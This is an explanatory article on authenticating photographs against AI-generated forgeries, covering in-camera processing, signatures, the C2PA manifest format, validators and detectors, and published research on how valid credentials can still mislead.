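# Authenticating photographs against AI-generated forgeries: signatures, watermarks, detection and their limits

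## What it means to prove that a photograph is real

Authenticating a photograph means finding out where it came from, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it shows what its publisher says it shows. Courts and newsrooms did this long before generative AI. But anyone can now type a sentence and get a photorealistic picture of an event that never happened, so a realistic appearance is very weak evidence that a picture is real. Apple (2026) gave this as its reason for building a camera mode that signs pictures as they are taken.

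Camera and software makers attach signed records to files, many of them in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. AI companies hide watermarks in the pictures their models produce, and researchers train software to spot synthetic images. Asking whether a photograph is real can mean asking at least four different questions, and each of these tools can help answer only some of them.

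### Four questions and five pictures

Proving that a photograph is real can involve establishing whether the image came from a camera's sensor, whether anyone has changed it since, when and where the camera took it, and whether the caption is true.

Detection research has mostly used a single label. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) criticizes the field for calling generated, edited and retouched pictures all "fake", and instead sorts pictures into four classes: straight from the camera, restyled by AI with the scene intact, altered in one part, and wholly synthetic. These classes help answer the first two questions. The other two mostly concern things outside the frame. A shop sign or a shadow may give a clue to the place or time of day, but the pixels alone will rarely establish either.

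Suppose five pictures of a flooded street are going around, the first four with the caption "Mill Street, this morning". A is a genuine photograph. B is an image that a model generated from scratch. C is photograph A after someone used an AI tool to remove a person from it. D is a photograph, taken with a real camera, of a screen showing B. E is photograph A, unaltered, but with a caption that gives a different town and date.

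| Picture | From a sensor? | Changed since? | Where and when taken? | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: genuine photograph | Yes | No | Mill Street, this morning | True |
| B: generated image | No | No original to change | Nowhere | False |
| C: A with a person removed by AI | Yes | Yes | Mill Street, this morning | True, but the picture misleads |
| D: photograph of a screen showing B | Yes | No | In front of a screen | False |
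| E: A with a false date and place | Yes | No | Mill Street, this morning | False |

A and E are the same file, byte for byte, so inspecting the image cannot distinguish them. A reader needs the caption and something to check it against. D is a harder case because the first two questions have the same answers for D as for A. A sensor recorded it, and nobody has altered it since. A method that answered those two questions perfectly would therefore pass A, D and E.

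### From light to finished file

Even "has anyone changed it?" turns out to be slippery, because a camera changes every picture before anyone sees it.

A sensor is a grid of cells that turn light into electrical charge. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over them, and each cell measures only one colour. A dedicated chip then turns these measurements into a picture within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in order. The chip subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives even in darkness, fills in dead cells from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. Demosaicing uses neighbouring cells to estimate the two colours that each cell did not measure. White balance corrects for the tint of the light source. Tone mapping reduces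 the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to the 256 or 1,024 of the finished picture, usually with some added contrast. Noise reduction smooths speckle, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore estimates, though they are closely tied to measurements, since a missing green value comes from measured greens a pixel or so away. Colours also depend on taste. Delbracio and colleagues mention that cameras sold in Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid colours than those sold in Europe and North America. Some processing is unavoidable because, as Apple points out, raw sensor values do not make a viewable image, so calling a photograph "unaltered" can only mean that it has not been altered since some agreed point.

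A phone's small lens opening gathers roughly a hundredth of the light that a large camera's does, so the phone takes several frames and merges them. Google's HDR+ method, for instance, combines two to eight. It picks a frame taken close to when the shutter is pressed as a reference, lines the others up with it and averages them tile by tile. Where another frame differs from the reference by much more than noise would explain, the method uses the reference instead. The merged photograph records a short stretch of time rather than a single instant, but everything in it still came through the lens.

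Recent phones put that last point in doubt. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a zoom of up to 100 times that runs a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, inside the camera app. Another feature checks up to 150 frames of a group and, if no single frame suits everyone, blends several into one. The result can show a combination of expressions that never occurred at any one moment. Apple's *Enhance RAW image processing with Core Image* (2026) explains that the company's software for raw files now uses one machine-learning model in place of separate demosaicing and noise-reduction steps. In its example, a very noisy photograph of crayons, the eye cannot tell the colours apart in the raw data, but each one is clear in the processed version.

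AI processing in a camera can invent detail instead of recovering it. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI zoom that sharpened a licence plate the lens could not resolve, and turned an R and an M into an A and an N. In other examples, AI enhancement changed a person's gaze and the shape of the mouth, and made a QR code in a dark scene unreadable. The researchers, several of whom work at Samsung, say that most such inventions are currently harmless, such as sharper edges. Their zoom experiments used published research models, not the software of a phone on sale, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They propose storing about 180 kilobytes of extra data in the file, from which software can approximately rebuild the picture as it was before the AI step.

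One workable test is whether a processing step changes the look of the scene or its content, which is close to the distinction *Beyond Real or Fake* draws between retouching and tampering. Demosaicing and tone mapping change only the look, so A remains a genuine photograph. The licence plate fails the test because its content changed, even though no person edited it. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, has a label for phone pictures that avoids the word "photograph". Pixel 10 images carry the description "computational capture", and those that the owner has changed with the phone's AI tools carry "Edited using Generative AI".

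### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Signed records rely on cryptography that has protected online payments for decades. The first part is a hash function, which computes a short number, called a hash, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes just one of the file's 40 bits, but the new hash begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as a given one, so the hash can stand in for the file.

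A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could change the file and compute a new hash. The signer therefore has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Checking software hashes the file it receives and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If someone signs the "hello" file and a third party changes it to "Hello", the checker gets 185f8db3, but the signature matches only 2cf24dba, so the check fails. Without the private key, the third party cannot make a new signature that passes.

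To show whose key it is, an issuer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a particular person, company or kind of device. Software that checks signatures keeps a list of the issuers it accepts. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how this works on Google's Pixel 10. A security chip in the phone generates and stores the private key. Google issues a certificate only after hardware-backed evidence from the phone shows that the phone is genuine and is running the genuine camera app.

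A valid signature on picture A shows that the signed data have not changed since someone, or some device, used that private key on them. The proof assumes that the key stayed secret and was used only to sign what its owner intended, that the issuer did its checks properly, and that the hash function is sound. It does not depend on what the picture shows, so anyone with an accepted key could sign B just as validly.

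A failed check also doesn't prove that a photograph is fake. If a messaging service recompresses A to save space, the bytes change and the old signature no longer matches, even though the picture still shows the same flooded street.

### Provenance, authenticity and truth

Provenance is a file's history: what made it, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Authenticity is whether the picture is what its publisher presents it as. Truth, in the narrow sense used here, is whether the statements accompanying the picture are correct. Provenance is evidence for authenticity and truth, but it doesn't prove either of them.

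People in the field use these words loosely, which causes confusion. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026), a critical security analysis of C2PA, uses "provenance" for the file's history and "authenticity" for questions such as whether the content truthfully represents events. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, uses "authenticity" for media with a verifiable origin and history and no deceptive manipulation, which is much closer to provenance, though it adds that signed metadata alone cannot tell a viewer whether content is "true". Apple has a third usage, "semantic authenticity", which requires an image to show faithfully what the sensor captured. D meets a literal reading of that requirement, since the sensor captured a screen.

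In March 2024 the BBC's verification team, BBC Verify, began a trial of Content Credentials, the public name for records in the C2PA format, on news pictures and video. Newsrooms often receive footage from phones that don't sign it, so the BBC combined a C2PA signature with the results of its journalists' manual checks (Marcus, *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, 2024). One early item was a video of a shootout in a cemetery in Haiti. In the label, the team explained how it had worked out the location and reported that the video had not appeared online before (PetaPixel, *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images*, 2024).

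On 28 March the BBC added a correction to its announcement, *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. A social media user had edited some of the gunfire into the soundtrack from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted the passage and revised its commentary.

The provenance record was valid, but it began only when the clip reached the BBC, and the tampering had happened before then. Nothing in the correction suggests that anyone broke the signature or that the BBC had the wrong cemetery. For everything before the clip arrived, viewers were relying on the journalists, whose checks had missed the borrowed sound. PetaPixel wrote that the BBC had verified the video "using the Content Credentials tool", but people did the verifying and the tool conveyed their findings. The launch announcement also oversold the feature by promising that it confirms where a video has come from. The clip resembles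 C in the flooded-street example, with the BBC's signature added after the edit.

### Three families of method and two kinds of error

A signed history is one of three ways to gather evidence about a picture. The second is a watermark that the company behind an image generator hides in an image's pixels, so that matching software can later recognise the image as that generator's work. The third is an estimate from a detector, which examines the pixels for traces of synthesis or editing and returns a score.

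Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, stresses the contrast between a cryptographic check, which an image passes or fails, and a probability. A detector gives only a probability, but it can score any picture, while signatures and watermarks help only with pictures that somebody prepared in advance. The NSA guidance warns against treating a missing record as a bad sign, since the photographer may have withheld it for privacy or used a camera that could not make one.

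All three can go wrong by accepting a fake or by rejecting a real photograph. Rejecting real photographs gets less attention than it deserves. Gregory, who has worked on the problem at the human-rights group WITNESS, recalls that the group began building its own capture tools about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false. Such doubt helps anyone with something to hide, an advantage called the liar's dividend.

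*LAION-Mobile* (2026) measured how often detectors wrongly flag real smartphone photographs as AI-generated. At a cut-off score of 0.5, some detectors raised no false alarms, while DIRE flagged up to 98.1% of the photographs. Having no false alarms doesn't necessarily make a detector good, because one that labels every picture real would also have none. The study's photographs predate generative processing in phones, so the error rates for pictures from the newest cameras are still unknown.

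When fakes are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a detector's alarms wrong. Suppose one picture in a hundred is fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real photographs. Out of 10,000 pictures, it flags 90 fakes and 495 real photographs, so about 85% of its alarms are wrong.

Those errors can happen without anyone trying to cause them. Someone who wants a check to fail can try to strip, spoof or bypass it. Stripping removes the record or the watermark, so B loses the sign of its origin or A loses the evidence in its favour. Ordinary processing often does this by accident. Spoofing makes a false picture pass as genuine, for example through a valid signature on B, or makes a genuine one pass as false, through a generator's watermark on A. Bypassing gets around the mechanism without tampering with it. D is the usual example. Gregory calls photographing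 a screen a common attack, and a camera that signs its pictures will sign that one too. E is also a bypass, because the false date and place are in a caption that the camera's signature does not cover.

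## How a signed record is attached to a photograph

If a photograph carried only a signature, the signature would stop matching as soon as a newspaper cropped the picture, and readers would learn very little about where the picture came from. The C2PA format tries to fix both problems by combining the signature with statements about the file and letting each program that edits the picture add its own signed record to the earlier ones.

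The format draws on two older projects. Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, mainly to keep credit and editing history attached to creative work. Project Origin, which included the BBC and Microsoft, aimed to let audiences confirm that a news item came from the publisher named on it. C2PA began work in 2021 on a single standard for both purposes and released version 1.0 that December. In slides from August 2024, C2PA (2024) reported sending version 2.1 to the International Organization for Standardization for fast-track adoption. By July 2026 the standard had reached version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

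### Assertions, claim and signature

C2PA calls a signed record a manifest. Under version 2.3 of its specification (C2PA, 2026), a camera or program builds a manifest from assertions, which are separately labelled statements about the file. One assertion might give the camera's make and lens, another might list the edits, and another might hold a thumbnail. Every standard manifest must include one hard binding, an assertion that contains a hash of the file.

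The camera or program then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each and names the device or software that made the list. It uses the private key to sign only the claim, but this also protects the assertions and the image. If someone alters a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they correct that hash, the hard binding no longer matches the claim, and if they correct the claim, the signature fails. They could still sign the altered file with their own key, so the manifest also includes the signer's certificate and those of any intermediate issuers.

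The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes only the created assertions to the signer. Gathered assertions, such as a caption that the photographer typed, come from elsewhere. The signature protects them from later changes, but the signer does not vouch for them.

If the camera writes picture A's coordinates only into the file's ordinary metadata, C2PA doesn't count them as the signer's statement, although the hard binding may well cover them, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. If the camera puts the same coordinates in a created assertion, the signer is stating that the picture was taken on Mill Street.

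A manifest can also include a time stamp from an outside authority. The camera or program sends the authority a hash based on the finished signature, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time. This shows that the signature existed by then, but not when the photograph was taken. Time stamps are optional, but a manifest without one stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. With one, a validator (the software that checks manifests) can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. An offline camera can't reach the authority, so C2PA lets a later manifest add the time stamp. The camera can also record the time from its own clock, but validators don't use that time to check the certificate.

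### Where the manifest sits in a JPEG

A JPEG file is a series of segments, each with a marker that gives its type. The manifest goes into segments of a type called APP11, before the compressed image data, where an ordinary picture viewer skips it. If the file has several manifests, they are kept together in a container called the manifest store. The last one is the active manifest, which describes the file in its current state.

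The manifest is stored inside the file and contains a hash of it, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover itself. C2PA avoids this with an exclusion range, which leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hard binding. The manifest's final size is also unknown until the program signs it, and a change in size would shift everything after it in the file. The program therefore first writes a dummy manifest with padding (C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes for the signature), then fills in the real hashes and signature without changing the total length.

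For JPEGs, C2PA prefers a variant of the hard binding that hashes the file's named segments instead of byte ranges. Both variants allow further parts of the file, such as ordinary metadata, to be left out of the hash, and those parts can change without breaking the signature.

### Picture A from the camera to the newspaper

C2PA recommends adding a new manifest at each significant event, such as a file's creation or its export from an editing program, but no more often than necessary, because signing takes some work. Suppose a photographer takes photograph A with a camera that signs, crops it on a laptop, and sends it to a newspaper, which publishes the cropped file without further changes. The file then contains three manifests.

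| Manifest | Signer | Main statements | Earlier manifest it refers to | Hash of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera | Created by this camera, with these settings, at this place | None | Full picture |
| 2 | Editing program | Opened, then cropped | Manifest 1 | Cropped picture |
| 3 | Newspaper | Published | Manifest 2 | None, as the picture has not changed |

C2PA uses the term "ingredient" for an existing file that goes into a new one. When the editing program opens A, it must validate the camera's manifest (manifest 1) and record the results in an ingredient assertion in manifest 2. That assertion points to manifest 1 and includes a hash of it, so manifest 2 fails validation if someone later substitutes a different camera manifest. The program also copies manifest 1 into the new file.

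The current form of the ingredient assertion contains a second hash, which covers only the camera's signature. C2PA lets later programs remove some earlier assertions, such as a location, if they record the removal, but they may not remove the list of edits or the hard binding. Removing an assertion changes the hash of manifest 1 but not the hash of its signature, so the second hash still links the two manifests.

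Manifest 3 is an "update manifest", which adds statements without changing the picture. It can record only a few kinds of action, such as publication or a change to metadata, and it has no hard binding because the one in manifest 2 still matches the picture. If the newspaper's website had resized the picture, the resized version would have needed a full manifest with a new hash.

After the crop, the file no longer contains the full version of A, so a validator can't recompute the hash in manifest 1. It can confirm that the camera signed a record of some picture and that the editing program named that picture as its starting point. But it has only the editing program's statement that the published picture was made from that one and that the change was a crop. If the program had used AI to remove a person, as in picture C, and had listed only a crop, every cryptographic check would still pass.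 A reader could compare the camera's thumbnail with the published picture, if the thumbnail is still in the file, but the validator doesn't.

A chain can also start after capture. If an ingredient has no manifest, the validator issues a notice rather than an error. This would have applied to the BBC's clip from Haiti, whose signed history began in the newsroom.

### What a validator checks

C2PA fixes the order of the checks only within the signature step, so software may arrange the others differently. A sensible sequence for the newspaper's file would be:

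1. Find the manifest store and take the last manifest as the active one. If a JPEG contains two stores, the validator treats both as invalid. If it contains none, the validator can look elsewhere, for instance at a web address in the file's metadata.
2. Find the claim and confirm that it has the required fields. A manifest with two claims fails.
3. Check the certificate and signature. The validator first confirms that both are of a permitted type, then looks for a valid time stamp, then follows the certificate's chain of issuers to one that it accepts. Only after that does it test whether the signature matches the claim.
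4. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. The manifest may contain a stored answer, or the validator may ask the issuer online.
5. Hash each assertion and compare the result with the claim. An assertion that is missing, or that the claim does not list, is an error.
6. Check the ingredients, which here means following the links back through manifests 2 and 1.
7. Hash the file, leaving out the exclusion ranges, and compare the result with the hard binding.

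A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the format's rules. It is "valid" if, in addition, the signature matches, the certificate was in force at the time of signing, and the issuer has not revoked the certificate. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an accepted issuer. C2PA's text is unclear about whether a valid manifest must also be trusted. Its rules for step 3 require the validator to reject a claim whose certificate leads to no accepted issuer, but its definitions allow a manifest to be valid without being trusted. C2PA's deployment guidance, written for organisations choosing products, follows the definitions and describes a valid manifest as an intact record whose signer may not be on the official list.

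If a manifest isn't valid, C2PA advises software not to display its contents. Software that displays them anyway must include a warning and must not attribute them to the signer.

### What the checks leave to the signer

The seven steps check only hashes, signatures, certificates and formatting. A validator can establish that the covered bytes have not changed since the active hard binding was made, that the assertions are the ones the signer signed, and that the signer's certificate came from a particular issuer. If there is a time stamp and the time-stamping authority is honest, it can also establish that the signature existed by a certain time. The validator passes on the stated camera model, location, settings and list of edits without testing them.

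The same goes for the field that declares a picture AI-generated. An AI company's tool that supports Content Credentials records that the file is new, adds an assertion identifying the content as AI-generated, notes the tool and the time, and signs the result. The declaration uses the digitalSourceType field, which C2PA added to its list of actions in October 2022. The "computational capture" label on Pixel photographs is another value of this field. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the declaration, but validation does not examine the pixels for traces of synthesis. If someone with an accepted key signs picture B and declares it a camera photograph, the validator will report the manifest as trusted.

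C2PA acknowledges this limit in its principles. Its specifications should cover only whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data is "good" or "bad". In its trust model, the viewer decides whether the assertions are true, using the signer's identity and any other available evidence.

The coalition is less careful when it addresses the public. On its website, C2PA writes that "consumers can trust that C2PA data was captured correctly" because a trusted implementation signed it. The signature alone doesn't justify that trust, because the implementation must also be well made and hard to subvert. The deployment guidance offers Content Credentials as a quick way to answer "Who created it?", but C2PA's trust model identifies the holder of the signing key. For picture A, that is the camera. The photographer's name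 is likely to be in a gathered assertion, which nobody vouches for.

### Who decides which signers count

The trust list is a validator's list of accepted certificate issuers. C2PA (2025) argues that this arrangement has worked for decades in digital communications, and cites similar lists for websites and electronic documents. An entry can have a start date and an end date, which the validator compares with the picture's time stamp. An issuer can therefore stop being accepted without making all its earlier pictures fail, but those without a time stamp will fail because the validator uses the current date for them.

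C2PA introduced its official trust list with version 2.0 in January 2024 and changed what a signature means. Earlier versions could record identified people and organisations among the actors in a file's history. The official list covers certificates for hardware and software, so a trusted signature on a photograph identifies a product.

During the early years, an interim list determined which signers C2PA's public checking website, Verify, would show as known. C2PA froze the list on 1 January 2026. Certificates on it continue to work until they expire, and pictures signed before their certificate expires stay valid under the older rules, but a validator that consults both lists must keep the two groups apart. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, Verify was still using the interim list after the freeze.

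Other bodies can keep lists too, and C2PA encourages validators to let users add them. The official list is for products, whereas IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* contains the certificates of news organisations, including Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Whether a validator reports a manifest as trusted therefore depends on its settings. If the newspaper in the example signs with such a certificate, a validator that uses only C2PA's list may well report manifest 3 as valid but not trusted, while one that has also loaded IPTC's list reports it as trusted.

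To get a certificate that leads back to the official list, a company has to put its product through C2PA's conformance program, which opened on 4 June 2025. The program assesses products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate issuers. It tests whether a product follows the specification and meets published security requirements, and it gives products that create manifests a security rating, called an assurance level. In an announcement quoted in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), Google describes Level 2 as the highest level defined so far. Google's Pixel camera app holds that level, and the company said no mobile app outside Android could yet reach it. The Pixel 10's security chip and Google's checks on the phone before it issues a certificate are examples of the security behind the rating.

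Fifty-four products from 31 companies had passed the program by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies outside the program can still make C2PA manifests and declare for themselves that they follow the specification. C2PA advises buyers to ask these companies for a demonstration, including a check of whether other tools recognise their output as valid.

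## When a valid signature misleads

A reader who checks the newspaper's file in a validator and sees "valid" will probably conclude that nobody has changed the file since the time shown. That conclusion holds only if the signature covers every byte that matters, the time stamp is the one that originally came with the signature, the signing key still deserves trust, and other validators give the same result. Researchers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

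Much of the evidence comes from an analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, posted in April 2026 and revised in June. They examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program. They also built a formal model of the core protocols, which describes who sends what to whom precisely enough to work out every way an attacker could interfere without breaking the cryptography.

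C2PA makes only two security claims, according to the team's summary. A validator should detect tampering with the credentials, and it should detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges. The team calls the second "weak file integrity" and adds three goals that it considers essential for any such system:

- The camera and the validator agree on the time stamp.
- Validators that use the same version and the same trust lists agree on whether a manifest is valid.
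- A validator detects a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

The team concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, but it does not dispute the underlying cryptography. None of its findings would let someone without an accepted key change the signed pixels of picture A and keep the camera's signature. The team set three of the goals itself, and C2PA never promised them, but the reader with the newspaper's file is relying on all three.

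### Bytes outside the signature

Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such photograph, and the signature remained valid. Proofmode Verify, a validator that had passed C2PA's conformance program, displayed the false location without detecting the change. Someone passing off the flood on Mill Street as a flood in another town, as in picture E, could change the file's location to match the false caption.

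This doesn't contradict C2PA's claim, which never covered excluded bytes. C2PA also doesn't treat a location in ordinary metadata as the signer's statement. But someone who sees a place name and a valid signature on the same page of a validator's results can hardly be expected to know that the signature doesn't cover the place name. At least part of the fault therefore lies with software that displays unprotected data without marking it.

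Exclusions are needed partly because the manifest can't contain a hash of itself, as the previous section explained. Some file formats add a similar problem. A PNG file, for example, stores a checksum for each of its parts, and the program can calculate the manifest's checksum only after signing. For the Pixel, the relevant reason is privacy. A photographer may want to delete the location before posting a picture taken at home, and an exclusion range allows this without breaking the signature. It also allows anyone to replace the location unnoticed.

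A location in an assertion is safer in this respect, because a program that removes it has to record the removal. But the World Privacy Forum cautions that individual products could override C2PA's privacy guidance and mechanisms. An ordinary photo app without C2PA support might also leave the assertion in place, so that the owner accidentally publishes a home address. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest handling the removal of a location with additional signatures, so that the rest of the metadata can stay protected.

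The Pixel's exclusion range covers one small item, and an honest camera app chose it. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, showed how a dishonest signer can misuse the same feature. The post contains a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026, and a genuine outside authority time-stamped it hours before the draw. Buchanan had photographed a real ticket before the draw and changed the numbers afterwards. Both the signature and the time stamp stayed valid because the manifest excluded the entire picture from the hard binding. The authority had correctly recorded when it saw the signature, but the signature protected none of the image. When Buchanan published the post on 2 October, none of the checking tools Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

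This attack needs a malicious signer with an accepted key, so it doesn't endanger picture A if an honest camera signed it. It is still serious, because an outside time stamp is the one part of a manifest that is supposed to be reliable even when the signer is lying. In June 2025, Neal Krawetz, a member of the Golaszewski team, had already included large exclusion ranges in a published list of C2PA's flaws. Buchanan added that a signer might create such a range on purpose.

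Validators could easily reject a manifest that excludes the whole file. Smaller exclusions are harder to judge, since a few unprotected bytes may be harmless or may change what the picture shows. Buchanan originally planned to recommend abolishing exclusions, but decided against it because of formats like PNG. Buchanan instead proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may leave out, and require validators to enforce the list. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to protect the entire file. Taken literally, that has the same problem with PNG, so Buchanan's proposal looks more practical.

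### Swapped time stamps

The camera requests a time stamp for its signature only after signing, so the signed data can't refer to that stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can therefore replace the stamp without a validator detecting the change. When they did this to an image, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the altered dates without indicating that they might not be original. They also report that conforming validators may accept conflicting time stamps as valid.

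C2PA keeps a separate trust list for time-stamp authorities, and an honest authority stamps only the current time, so a substitute stamp can make a signature look newer than it is but not older. The team's summary doesn't spell out this limit on the damage. The substitute stamp is still true in the narrow sense that the signature did exist by the time stated. The swap should also stop working once the signer's certificate has expired, because the new stamp would then show a time when the certificate was no longer valid.

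With news pictures, though, the deception often consists of making an old picture look newer. Old flood photographs recirculate when new floods happen, and one signed last month could carry a timestamp from this morning. Buchanan's lottery ticket has the opposite error, because its new pixels appear to be old.

The team would fix this by putting time-stamped statements inside the signed data, where nobody could swap them unnoticed. The camera would presumably need a network connection before it signs, which photographers in a disaster area often don't have. A stamp added later would still be useful as a latest possible date, if validators label it that way.

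### Revoked and expired certificates

When a key or a camera turns out to be unsafe, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional for validators. Golaszewski and colleagues found that many validators that had passed the conformance program did not check properly, and that some accepted credentials already known to be compromised.

Their example is an AI-generated image that Adam Horshack gave a valid signature using a Nikon Z6 III, through a flaw described in the next section. Nikon revoked its certificates and stated that the credentials on affected images were no longer proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator,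 reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificates.

This finding is the strongest support for the team's claim that all five goals fail. Someone who can still use a compromised key can alter the picture, rewrite the statements about it and sign everything again, and a validator that skips the revocation check will accept the result.

C2PA made checking a certificate's current status optional because of privacy concerns. The only method it permits is a protocol called OCSP, in which the validator queries the issuer about one particular certificate. The issuer then learns that somebody is looking at something signed with it. Google (2025) uses a new key and certificate for every Pixel photograph, so that nobody can link a person's anonymous pictures to their public ones by comparing keys. A query about such a certificate would therefore point to a single photograph.

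The older alternative is a revocation list. The issuer publishes a list of all revoked certificates, and the validator downloads it and searches it for the photograph's certificate, so the issuer never learns which picture is being checked. C2PA forbids these lists, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that they protect privacy much better than OCSP. They seem to be right about this, and the privacy concern is a reason to change how validators check for revocation rather than to make the check optional. Lists can grow long, however, since one faulty phone with a separate certificate for each picture could add thousands of entries. An OCSP answer stored in the manifest needs no query, but if it dates from the time of signing, it can't reflect a fault discovered later.

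Even a strict check doesn't settle how to treat pictures from before the revocation. In version 1.0 of its specification, C2PA promised that people could validate manifests "indefinitely", even if the signer's credentials later expired or were revoked. That makes sense for a photographer's archive, which shouldn't lose its value because a certificate has expired. But a rule that protects every earlier signature would also protect Horshack's image, which predates Nikon's revocation. To reject that image, a revocation has to apply back to when the flaw existed, and honest owners of the same camera then lose their credentials too.

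In practice, manifests have not stayed valid indefinitely either. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State, the office that oversees the state's elections. The image passed validation in January 2025, but a year later both Verify and Adobe's Inspect rejected the unchanged file. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates and says that some signed media became unverifiable within months. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Trusted time stamps are meant to prevent this problem, but they are optional too.

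Adobe's Inspect accepted an AI-generated picture whose certificate Nikon had revoked, and rejected an unaltered official image, apparently because too much time had passed.

### Certificates in the wrong hands

All of this assumes that the issuer gave the certificate to the right signer in the first place.

Google uses attestation, a device's signed report about its own hardware and software state, to decide whether to issue a Pixel its certificates. The report includes whether the phone started up with official software and which security update it has, but some kinds of compromise change neither. In August 2026 Buchanan reported that Google's servers would also issue certificates to phones under an attacker's control. The private key stays locked in the security chip, but whoever controls the phone can have the chip sign any image. Buchanan demonstrated this with an AI-generated picture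 whose credentials described it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. None of the validator's checks could catch this, because the certificate is genuine and the signature matches.

The usual remedy would be to revoke the phone's certificates, but Google's privacy design makes this difficult. Google says that giving each picture its own certificate makes it "cryptographically impossible" to link two photographs. If so, finding one forgery from a compromised phone would not help anyone find the others.

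An issuer can also lose control of its own keys. This happened in October 2026 to eMudhra, an issuer on the website trust lists that C2PA cites as a precedent for its own. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported that anyone could recover the private keys for eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates in less than a second. Such a key should be an enormous random number, but one of eMudhra's was 4 and the others each fit into a single byte, according to Hanno (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*. With these keys, a stranger could have issued trusted certificates in eMudhra's name.

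Hanno writes that nothing like it had happened before among the issuers that browsers trust, so the web's record gives C2PA some support. The incident also shows how long an elementary mistake can go unnoticed. Hanno develops badkeys, a tool that looks for insecure keys, and it regularly scanned a collection that already included the affected certificates. A contributor had proposed a check for this kind of key eleven months before the discovery, but Hanno had not yet added it.

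The compromised keys were for website certificates. If an issuer on C2PA's list made the same mistake, forgers could create certificates for cameras that don't exist. Validators that don't check for revocation could keep accepting those certificates even after the issuer had found the problem.

### Validators that disagree

Some disagreements between validators arise because they use different trust lists. Golaszewski and colleagues exclude these cases from their definition of consistency and still count consistency among the goals that C2PA fails to meet. In their tests, widely used tools gave conflicting results about whether an image was valid and whether it was AI-generated. The researchers blame overly liberal rules, missing information such as version numbers, and a certification process that doesn't examine source code.

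Programming errors can add to the confusion. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a medium-severity flaw in the Content Authenticity Initiative's software, which did not check certificates properly. An attacker could exploit it by luring a victim to a malicious web page. The flaw affects only versions before a certain release, so updating the software removes it, but no change to the specification would have prevented it.

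C2PA's conformance program is supposed to catch products that don't follow the rules. *Raising the bar for trust*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, says the program ensures that products implement Content Credentials "correctly and with full compatibility". But Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program relies largely on what companies report about themselves, without anyone examining how the products work, and that it sets no security requirements for validators. The two products that gave conflicting results on the Nikon image had both passed the program, which is hard to reconcile with "full compatibility".

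### Who would have to fix what

Some of these problems need a change to the specification, while others are up to software makers or to the bodies that certify products and issue certificates.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| False location in an exclusion range | Specification; also validators that display unprotected data | Protect ordinary metadata, with extra signatures for deletions |
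| Whole picture left outside the signature | Specification | A fixed list of permitted exclusions for each format |
| Swapped time stamp | Specification | Time-stamped statements inside the signed data |
| Revoked certificate accepted | Specification, which makes the check optional; also software | Compulsory checks by a method that protects privacy |
| Contradictory results | Software and governance | Consistency requirements and independent security audits |
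| Certificate issued to a compromised phone | Governance of certificate issue, and phone security | None that Buchanan considers realistic on Android |

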